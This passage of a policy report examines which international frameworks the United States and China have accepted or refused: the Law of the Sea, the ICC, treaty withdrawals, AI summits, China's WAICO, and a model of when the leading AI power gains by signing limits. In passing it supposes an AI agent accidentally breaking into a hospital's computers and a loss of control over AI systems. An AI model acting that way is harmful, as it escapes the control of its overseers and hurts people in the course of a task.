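Other industrial countries shared the objection, and new talks produced a separate agreement in July 1994. According to Brookings, a Washington research institute, it addressed all of the Reagan administration's concerns. The agreement dropped the production limits and mandatory technology transfer, and gave the United States a permanent seat on the Authority's Council. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2007) concluded that the Authority could not impose a substantive obligation or a cost on the United States without American consent. The United States signed the agreement on 29 July 1994, and President Bill Clinton sent it and the convention to the Senate that October.

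The same concession worked on American allies. Most NATO members joined the Law of the Sea Convention only after the 1994 agreement, including Germany that year and Britain in 1997. By 2007 the United States and Turkey were the only NATO members that had not joined.

### Thirty-four senators

A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 opponents can defeat one that the other 66 support. The convention has never reached a vote of the full Senate. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee from 1995, declined to hold hearings on it. After he retired, the committee approved the convention by 19 votes to 0 in 2004 and by 17 to 4 in 2007, but the Senate's leaders did not schedule a floor vote either time.

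By 2007 the convention's supporters included President George W. Bush, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, every living former head of the Navy, the main oil industry association and several environmental groups. Five organisations, most of them small conservative groups, wrote to the committee to oppose it.

The committee tried again in 2012. The Arms Control Association's *Is All Hope LOST for the Law of the Sea Treaty?* reports that 31 Republican senators signed a letter promising to vote against the convention. Three more announced their opposition on 16 July, and the Associated Press' *Sea Treaty all but dead, 34 GOP senators oppose* reported that opponents now had enough votes to block it. Democrats and their allies held 53 seats and needed 14 of the 47 Republicans, but only 13 had not declared their opposition.

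Two of the senators who voted no in 2007, Jim DeMint and David Vitter, explained why the 1994 changes had not satisfied them. They quoted Reagan's diary for 29 June 1982, in which he wrote that he would not sign "even without seabed mining provisions". Reagan's chief negotiator, James Malone, thought the whole scheme was meant to redistribute the world's wealth. If the diary reflects Reagan's settled view, his public statement the next year gave only part of his reasons.

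One of DeMint and Vitter's narrower complaints was that the United States would have one vote among more than 150 in the Authority's Assembly, and no veto there. This was correct but less serious than it sounds, because under the 1994 agreement the Assembly must base most important decisions on recommendations from the Council. Another was that countries would have to pay the Authority up to 7 per cent of the value of oil and gas produced on the outer continental shelf. But the oil companies, which would have borne much of this cost, wanted the United States to join because the convention would give them clearer rights to drill there.

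The law of the sea case therefore counts against the claim that a state joins once the founders address its objections to the terms. The concessions satisfied US presidents of both parties, the armed forces and the companies, but ratification depended on senators who objected to giving any international body such authority. Germany and Britain could join without the support of two-thirds of a legislative chamber. If ratification had required only a simple majority in the Senate in 2012, the convention would probably have passed.

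### Following the rules and mining the seabed

American senators could also reject the convention without losing most of its benefits. The United States claims a 12-mile territorial sea and a 200-mile economic zone, and its navy uses the passage rights the convention describes. Other countries generally respect these claims because they regard the rules as customary law, which binds even states that haven't joined the convention.

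The Senate even approved part of the system while Helms still chaired the committee. In 1996 the United States ratified an agreement on fish stocks that carries out some of the convention's provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Implementing Agreements Under the United Nations Convention*. States could join the agreement without joining the convention.

The United States never promised to follow the rules on seabed mining. In 1980 Congress passed a law that let American companies mine the international seabed until a treaty was in place. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration issued four exploration licences under that law in 1984. Two are still active, and nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially.

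On 24 April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered NOAA to issue licences and permits faster. In January 2026 the agency began to let companies apply at the same time for permission to explore and permission to mine. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2026) reports that by 18 November five companies had submitted applications that met the legal requirements, but that NOAA had issued no new licences or permits. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with an American subsidiary, expected a decision on its application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

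The Metals Company's other subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the International Seabed Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. Its American application overlaps parts of the same areas. The company seems to have applied under American law because the Authority has not finished its rules for commercial mining. Across the main nodule field, between Hawaii and Mexico, the areas companies hold or have requested under American law are about half as large as those the Authority has set aside for mining, according to Alberts and Alegría's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*.

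NOAA argues that mining is one of the freedoms of the high seas. The Authority and the European Commission dispute this, and 172 parties have ratified a convention that gives the Authority control of these minerals. An American permit might therefore be worth little abroad, because another country could refuse to let a company land or process the minerals there, or could sponsor a rival claim to the same area. NOAA itself warned in 2017 that a company's rights under American law "are not secured internationally".

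The United States has also begun leasing seabed in its own waters. Tomassoni (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* that a company had bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres. This policy challenges the convention much less, because the convention lets coastal states control the minerals on their own continental shelves.

### Using the International Criminal Court without joining it

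The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and other grave offences. The United States and China both voted against its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, in 1998. American officials objected mainly that the court could try citizens of non-member countries for crimes allegedly committed in a member's territory. The Clinton administration signed the treaty in 2000, on the last day it was open for signature, but in May 2002 the Bush administration told the United Nations that the United States did not intend to join.

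The Security Council can refer a situation in any country to the court, even one that is not a member. The five permanent members can veto a referral, so the United States and China can help send other countries' leaders to the court while protecting their own.

In March 2005 the UN Security Council voted eleven to none to refer the war in Darfur, in western Sudan, to the International Criminal Court. The United States and China abstained, though either could have vetoed the referral. The Bush administration had described the killings in Darfur as genocide, so a veto would have been hard to defend. In return for abstaining, it obtained a clause that kept the court from trying personnel from non-member states other than Sudan, including the United States, for their part in operations in Sudan. In February 2011 the Council voted unanimously, with the United States and China in favour, to refer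 Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi's forces were attacking protesters. That resolution contained a similar exemption.

American cooperation with the International Criminal Court ended when the court investigated Americans and their allies. In 2020 the Trump administration sanctioned the court's prosecutor and a senior colleague over an investigation in Afghanistan that included American conduct. President Joe Biden lifted the sanctions in 2021, and in 2023 he ordered officials to share evidence of Russian crimes in Ukraine. In November 2024 the court issued a warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister. Trump authorised new sanctions in February 2025, and by the end of that year they covered the prosecutor, both deputy prosecutors and eight judges.

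A government that accepted the International Criminal Court would cooperate in at least some cases that went against its interests. The United States has supported the court's work in Sudan, Libya and Ukraine, where the United States had little to fear from a trial. Twenty years after the Darfur referral, it was no closer to joining the court, so this kind of cooperation does not seem to lead to membership.

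### How often states leave, and how often they return

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, summarise a study of 534 organisations and 198 countries. They used news reports, archives and other sources to identify 488 exits between 1914 and 2022. Of these, 387 were voluntary withdrawals, or three or four a year, and the rest were suspensions. Withdrawals have not become more common, although there are now many more organisations to leave.

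Countries were more likely to withdraw when their policy preferences had moved away from those of other members, or when their power was declining. The second finding fits a bargaining explanation. A declining state has reason to press its demands before its leverage shrinks, whereas a rising state can wait. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, the two researchers estimate that in about two-thirds of withdrawals, governments hoped to negotiate some change.

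A member can often win concessions just by threatening to leave. By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to withdraw. In 2018 the Trump administration announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rates that postal services pay one another, but stayed after winning lower costs for the United States. Hold-up by a member can work for the same reasons as hold-up by a state outside.

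Populist and nationalist governments were not consistently more likely to leave international organisations, although some other researchers have found that nationalism matters. About half of the countries that withdrew later returned to the same organisation, usually because it had changed or a different government had come to power. That share will probably rise somewhat, since countries that left recently have had less time to return.

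These figures cover only formal organisations with a founding treaty, at least three members and a permanent staff, so they leave out the Paris Agreement and the missile treaties. A state also cannot rejoin a two-party treaty that has ended. The number of withdrawals depends heavily on the definition used. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 18 American withdrawals before 2026, while the *ExitUS Dataset* lists more than 160 times since 1945 that the United States withdrew support from an agreement or organisation. Those were not confined to recent years or to presidents who preferred to act alone.

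### What leaving costs

A government that breaks with one framework might find it harder to make agreements elsewhere. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt, 2023) tested this with multilateral treaties registered at the United Nations between 1945 and 2010, using 222 cases in which one state was the first to leave a treaty while the others remained.

For each case, he compared the remaining members with similar countries that had never belonged to the treaty. He counted each group's new ratifications of treaties that the departing state had already joined. Both groups followed the same trend before the exit. Over the seven years from the exit, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer such treaties than the comparison group, whose behaviour did not change.

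For a typical treaty with 25 remaining members, Schmidt calculates that those members made about 29 fewer such ratifications in that time than the 368 they would otherwise have made. The effect was larger when the exit attracted more public attention, and it spread to treaties on other subjects mainly when the state had left a security or economic treaty.

Schmidt concludes that when a country leaves a treaty, the remaining members react to its breaking a promise to them. Non-members did not become more cautious, although every exit is public, which suggests that the members were not simply reacting to a bad reputation. Cooperation also did not fall before the exit, which suggests that the exit did not just reflect a relationship that was already failing. But his measure gives a minor technical treaty the same weight as a major arms agreement, and members may differ from non-members in ways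 he could not observe.

An 8 per cent reduction is also a modest penalty for a great power, especially if its government wants fewer treaties anyway. The remaining members may even benefit. Schmidt (2024) argues in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law* that an exit pushes them to reform the treaty, but also makes it harder to negotiate with the departing state on other subjects.

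### Accepted, then abandoned

| Framework | How the United States entered | How it left, or how the treaty ended | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | Act of Congress, 1946; returned 2003 and 2023 | Left 1984 and 2018; gave notice again in 2025 | Member until 31 December |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Senate, 88 to 2, 1972 | President withdrew, 2002 | Ended |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Senate, 93 to 5, 1988 | President withdrew, 2019 | Ended |
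| New START | Senate, 71 to 26, 2010 | Expired, February 2026 | Ended |
| Paris Agreement | President alone, 2016 and 2021 | President withdrew, 2020 and 2026 | In force without the United States |

American membership in UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, shows that acceptance can change with elections. Reagan's administration withdrew over the agency's management and politics. George W. Bush rejoined after the agency had cut its budget and changed its hiring, and he also wanted support for the coming war in Iraq. Trump withdrew over what his administration called bias against Israel. Biden rejoined in 2023, partly because China was gaining influence in the agency while the United States was absent. A rival's growing role can therefore draw a great power back into a body, at least one it helped to found.

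The 1987 missile treaty lasted much longer. The United States accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, Russia denied it, and the Trump administration withdrew in August 2019. On-site inspections had ended in 2001, as the treaty specified, so inspectors could not help settle the dispute.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, so neither government had to withdraw to end it. For the first time in decades, no treaty limited the world's two largest nuclear arsenals.

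On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies. This was a smaller change than it sounds, because only six are formal organisations by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's definition, and some of the others have no member states. The United States stayed in the United Nations, NATO and the World Bank, where it has far more influence. But it had never before left more than two formal organisations in a year, and it completed its separate withdrawal from the World Health Organization that same month. Some of the 66 withdrawals require a waiting period, so a few could still be reversed before they take effect.

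### Easy to enter, easy to leave

An executive agreement is an international commitment that a president makes without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement this way, and Donald Trump also left it without a Senate vote. Trump's second withdrawal took one year, but his first took almost four because the agreement barred members from giving notice until it had been in force for three years.

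Suppose a framework's supporters hold the presidency for half of a twenty-year period. An executive agreement would keep the United States in the framework for about ten years. A treaty with a one-in-five chance of passing the Senate would keep it in for only four years on average, even if no president ever withdrew. The executive agreement is better by this measure, but ten years split into several short periods may be worth little to a country that must close factories or destroy weapons in return.

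Senate approval makes a commitment harder to enter but not much harder to leave. George W. Bush and Trump ended the two missile treaties without a vote, although the Senate had approved them almost unanimously. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Jimmy Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, and it has never settled who has the power to end treaties. The missile treaties still lasted about thirty years each, while neither period of American membership in the Paris Agreement lasted more than five. This is partly because leaving an arms treaty frees the rival to build weapons too, whereas the other members of the Paris Agreement mostly kept their targets when the United States left.

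Treaties are also harder to rejoin. Biden sent a letter to the United Nations on his first day in office, and the United States was back in the Paris Agreement thirty days later. The January 2026 withdrawal list includes the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate approved. Only members of that convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so once the withdrawal takes effect, a later president would have to rejoin the convention before returning to Paris. American lawyers disagree about whether rejoining the convention would need a new Senate vote.

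Congress can try to make leaving a treaty harder. In December 2023 it passed a law forbidding the president to withdraw from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No president has tested the law, and the courts might rule that Congress cannot impose such a limit.

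## What have the United States and China accepted and refused on AI?

By December 2026, neither the United States nor China had accepted an international limit on the AI systems it develops. Both had endorsed several general declarations, and they had agreed to discuss risks with each other and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The United States opposed giving international bodies authority over AI, while China had founded its own AI organisation in Shanghai.

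### From Bletchley to Lima

On 1 November 2023 the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. They warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate on research and policy, but left each government to make its own rules.

China took part in the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement. That November the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models. China was not among the network's ten founding members.

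The two countries were more accommodating at the United Nations, where they supported each other's non-binding resolutions on AI. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills, which the United States supported.

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but announced no agreement. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists American officials from the White House and the State and Commerce departments, and Chinese officials from five ministries and agencies and a Communist Party office. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department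 led China's delegation, with the technical agencies in support. China seemed to treat the talks mainly as a way to stabilise relations, much as it had treated climate talks, while the Americans treated them as a matter of national security and technology.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their published accounts of the meeting. The statement required nothing new of the United States, whose 2022 nuclear policy already kept a human in such decisions. It did not cover other weapons or provide any way to check compliance. The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) notes that little cooperation followed over the next year and a half.

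### American refusals in Paris and New York

President Donald Trump's administration was less willing to sign multilateral texts. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and warned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes.

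Britain also declined to sign, but its government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security. Negotiators could have met those objections by redrafting. Vance objected to the text's aim, so his objection was closer to Senator Borah's in 1919.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed, without a vote, to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's forty experts would serve as individuals and write reports on the civilian uses of AI, but would have no power over governments or companies. A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

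The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. China and most American allies voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel has forty scientists and can only write reports, so it could hardly exercise centralised control. The American government therefore seems to have objected to the UN taking up the subject at all.

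Yet the United States endorsed a declaration at an AI summit in New Delhi about a week later, as did China. The declaration was voluntary and gave no international body any authority. At the same summit, Kratsios repeated that the United States rejected global governance of AI. Earlier that month, at a conference in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles for using AI in war, but the United States and China both refused.

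In June, a State Department official said the US administration opposed working with international governing bodies on any framework for developing or using AI, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The official said the administration was still talking to allies and saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues.

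The United States has signed one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Biden administration signed it in September 2024 but never obtained the Senate's consent to ratify it. No state had ratified it by August 2026 (Magliveras 2026).

### The organisation in Shanghai

The Chinese government proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Three days earlier, the White House had published an AI plan in which it promised to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. According to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025), Chinese officials wanted the new organisation to narrow the AI gap between rich and poor countries and to align governments' strategies, rules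 and technical standards.

According to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026), no country formally announced over the next year that it would join. Then, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Most of the founders were in Asia and Africa, and the others included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the organisation as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

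António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the ceremony. The next day he said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, among them Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, 38 countries had signed.

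The agreement gives WAICO four purposes, which Magliveras sets out article by article:

- to develop and apply AI with a focus on people, so that it is available to all
- to expand international cooperation and create a fair, non-discriminatory environment for developing AI
- to make AI technologies and services easier to obtain in countries that lack them
- to deal together with the risks of AI and promote AI that is safe, ethical and trustworthy

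It then lists six functions for WAICO: matching members that need AI with those that can supply it; helping countries build skills; coordinating strategies, rules and technical standards; supporting joint science and open-source software; promoting global governance in line with the UN's work; and cooperating with other international organisations. WAICO's work covers only civilian AI.

WAICO has two organs, a Council of all the members and a Secretariat. The Council can make decisions only if two-thirds of the members attend. It tries to reach consensus, and if it fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. If all 38 signatories became members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes would be enough if all 26 voted. China hosts the headquarters and has run the project so far, but under these rules it could not block a decision alone, whereas it can at the Asian Infrastructure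 Investment Bank.

Any state can join WAICO if the Council approves, and a member can leave with a year's notice. Members pay contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union. WAICO may also take money from companies and individuals if the Council agrees and the money does not distort its purposes. AI companies could therefore help fund an organisation that coordinates the rules they follow.

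The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. Magliveras warns that an organisation with three members could act on a single vote, because two members would be enough for a meeting. This could happen only if the other member present abstained, since one vote out of two falls short of the required two-thirds. But he is right that such a small organisation would be multilateral in name only.

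Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization on 6 November. Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman as saying that China was the first country to do so. Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reports that the Russian government accepted it later that month. It is unclear whether a third country had followed by early December. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) dates the agreement's entry into force to 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so the first date may be a mistake.

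### Safety body or development body?

WAICO is mainly a development and standards organisation. Safety appears in one of its four purposes, but its functions do not include testing models, inspecting data centres, investigating accidents or limiting what anyone may build. The International Atomic Energy Agency also began by promoting a technology, but its Statute provided for inspectors from the start.

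China's promises to members also concern development. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, and offered 30 countries access to a Chinese AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather, according to PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*. In November the foreign ministry spokesman said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation with developing countries and on building their skills.

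At the conference where he launched WAICO, Xi called for monitoring systems and emergency mechanisms to keep AI "secure and controllable". Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that the conference's statement supported safeguards for the most advanced models and defined limits on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. But the statement is separate from the founding agreement and does not add to WAICO's powers.

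Coordinating technical standards could still affect safety, for example if members agreed on how to test a model before a hospital uses it. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance* expects standards to spread mainly through the Chinese models and equipment that members adopt, rather than through official documents. It adds that some studies have found the safeguards of leading Chinese models easier to get around than those of comparable Western ones. Members that adopted the Chinese models would then be relying on weaker safeguards.

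WAICO's membership also limits what it could do about the most advanced AI. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* notes that most members have little technological capability. Members other than China could agree to strict rules for the most powerful models, but they have no such models to restrict.

### Washington's own coalitions

The State Department had begun building its own coalition before the ceremony in Shanghai. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on securing AI's supply chain, including minerals, energy, computer chips and advanced manufacturing. It started with seven signatories. India joined in February 2026, and a summit in Washington in late June added ten partners, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands, bringing the total to 24, according to AI Central's newsletter article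 *Tug-of-War*. In June the State Department also gathered signatures for a separate AI Opportunity Statement on expanding AI infrastructure and use, which had 35 signatories by August.

Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO is a safety body. They deal with different issues, so a country can belong to both without breaking a promise to either. As of August, Kazakhstan was the only country in both.

American officials wanted to discourage this. In August Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the Opportunity Statement. *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026) quotes its warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". An American official argued that a country could not be a trusted partner in one camp while taking part in a rival initiative led by China, according to *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026). Lin Jian,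 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied that every country had the right to choose its partners.

The letter is weaker evidence of policy than these headlines suggest. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reports that the letter was an undated draft that had not yet been sent, and that it did not name China or WAICO. It warned only against "duplicative initiatives", although most readers would have understood what that meant.

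The United States had more success than in 2015, when it asked its allies to stay out of China's development bank and most of them joined. A person familiar with the American position told reporters that the small overlap in membership showed that most Pax Silica countries had declined to support WAICO. The small overlap does not prove that American pressure kept them out. The bank offered its founders a say in decisions and a chance at construction contracts, whereas WAICO mostly offers training and access to technology, which Germany and Japan need less.

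Washington's partners had also learned that the United States could withdraw its technology. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on national security grounds. The order included citizens of friendly countries, and Anthropic temporarily shut out other customers too because it could not check nationality quickly enough. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

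### The talks between Washington and Beijing

While competing for partners, the two governments resumed talks with each other. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic had restricted another model, Mythos Preview, to keep hackers from exploiting it. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on television that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman confirmed less, saying that the presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

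Xi went to Washington in September, and on the 25th the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a two-way communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Bessent had worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, China's account of the summit also included a dialogue in November and a mechanism for communicating about AI incidents.

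The fact sheet did not specify which incidents would call for a message or what it would have to contain. For example, the published terms do not show whether Washington would have to tell Beijing if an AI agent run by an American company accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. By contrast, a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required each to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war.

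A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

In a speech in New York on 10 November 2026 about the coming summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

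Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. In the Chinese account, reported by Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The next day Bessent said, more specifically, that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

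| Subject | American source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|
| Government dialogue on AI | White House fact sheet, September | Foreign ministry, May and September |
| Channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet, September | Foreign ministry, September |
| Keeping AI under human control | Bessent, 10 November | Account of Xi's remarks, 19 November |
| Keeping models from non-state actors | Bessent, May | Not in the May announcement |
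| Exchanging methods for testing models | Bessent, 10 November | Not in the account of Shenzhen |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, 20 November | Not in the account of Shenzhen |

Both governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel. The evidence for the military understanding comes from one American official, who described it differently at two points in the same interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. Under the second version, a drone could choose its own targets once a general had ordered an attack, which the first version would rule out.

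Xi's remark about human control fits either version, but it did not mention the armed forces. In 2024 both governments put the commitment on nuclear weapons in writing. Until they do the same for this commitment, it is better to treat it as Bessent's account of a conversation.

The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting still called it artificial intelligence. The difference is minor, but it is another reason to compare the two governments' texts before concluding that they agree.

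Reports of the Shenzhen summit did not describe any results from the dialogue due that month. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The main business left for that meeting was tariffs and a trade truce. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the truce would run until 10 January 2027.

### Competition continues

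Trump described the limits of the new cooperation the day after the White House published its terms. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to "open it up" with China, because the United States was, by his estimate, a year or more ahead. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is hard to reconcile with that second remark, unless the methods reveal little about the models.

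The United States also tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced China could buy under licence. He called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using.

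China has not offered to slow down either. In 2025 its government set a target for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarised Xi's July speech in four points, of which the first was openness and innovation-driven development and the second was awareness of risk. Xi also called on the world to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint directed mainly at American chip controls. China's government supports safeguards but wants the restrictions that slow its own companies removed.

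Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Its signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The absence of the United States and China is weak evidence of what they wanted, because almost every other country was absent too. They may have preferred to keep incident alerts between their two governments, since they had agreed to a similar arrangement with each other.

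### What kind of acceptance this is

The American–Chinese arrangement is closest to a bilateral substitute, but it is far weaker than the missile treaty of 1972, which set numerical limits that each side could check by satellite. The published terms commit the two governments to talk and to open a channel, but do not require either to change the AI it builds.

The arrangement is also easy to abandon. In July 2024 China suspended talks with the United States on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan, and it could do the same with this dialogue. Trump agreed to it without Congress, so he or a later president could also end it without Congress.

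Trump resumed talks on AI with China, which the Biden administration had also held in 2024. Both governments had already accepted such talks, so this is not a reversal for either country. The United States has not joined a body that it had refused, or a successor to one. It is also not following WAICO's rules from outside, because WAICO has no rules yet.

We cannot tell how much China's leadership of WAICO explains why the United States stayed out. The United States also voted against the UN's scientific panel, which no rival leads and which has no power over anyone, so it would probably have stayed out of WAICO even if France or India had founded it. To isolate the effect of Chinese leadership, we would need to see the United States join an AI body with real functions led by a friendly country and then refuse similar terms from China.

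## When would the country ahead in AI gain by signing?

An agreement with real limits on AI would require more of the leading country than the dialogue and incident channel of 2026, because that country would have to give up some of its chance of winning outright. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) offers a simple model of that choice. The report proposes equipping AI chips with a secure processor that could prove what a chip has been doing or stop it from breaking agreed rules, but the model would apply to any agreement that limits AI development.

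### The value of racing

Two powers have agreed to limit AI development, and each can keep to the limits or secretly break them. If one catches the other cheating, it drops the limits too and they race. The model has four terms:

- *U(C)* is the value of the agreement to each power, set at 1.
- *U(W)* is the value of winning the race, which means gaining a decisive technological advantage without a catastrophe.
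- *P(doom)* is the probability that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe for both, for example through a war between them or a loss of control over AI systems.
- *P(W | D)* is the probability that a power wins if it is the first to defect, or break the agreement.

Losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. A power keeps the agreement if it expects less than 1 from breaking it:

*U(W)* × (1 − *P(doom)*) × *P(W | D)* < 1

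Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning is worth 1.5 times as much to a government as keeping the agreement, assuming that governments want more power but care most about keeping what they have. They put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, partly because the median respondent in a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. If the risk is 10 per cent, a power keeps the agreement unless cheating would give it at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, that threshold falls to 56 per cent.

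If the risk of catastrophe is above 1 − 1/*U(W)*, or one-third when winning is worth 1.5, cheating does not pay even for a power that is certain to win. (The paper prints this threshold as 1/*U(W)*, but its own inequality gives 1 − 1/*U(W)*.)

The same formula applies to a country deciding whether to sign, except that the leader is more likely to win. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the leader should sign. At a 10 per cent risk, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, so the leader should race. The table shows what racing is worth for other values. The leader should sign wherever the figure is below 1.

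| Chance of winning | 5% risk | 10% risk | 20% risk | 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 65% | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 80% | 1.14 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 1.35 | 1.28 | 1.14 | 0.86 |

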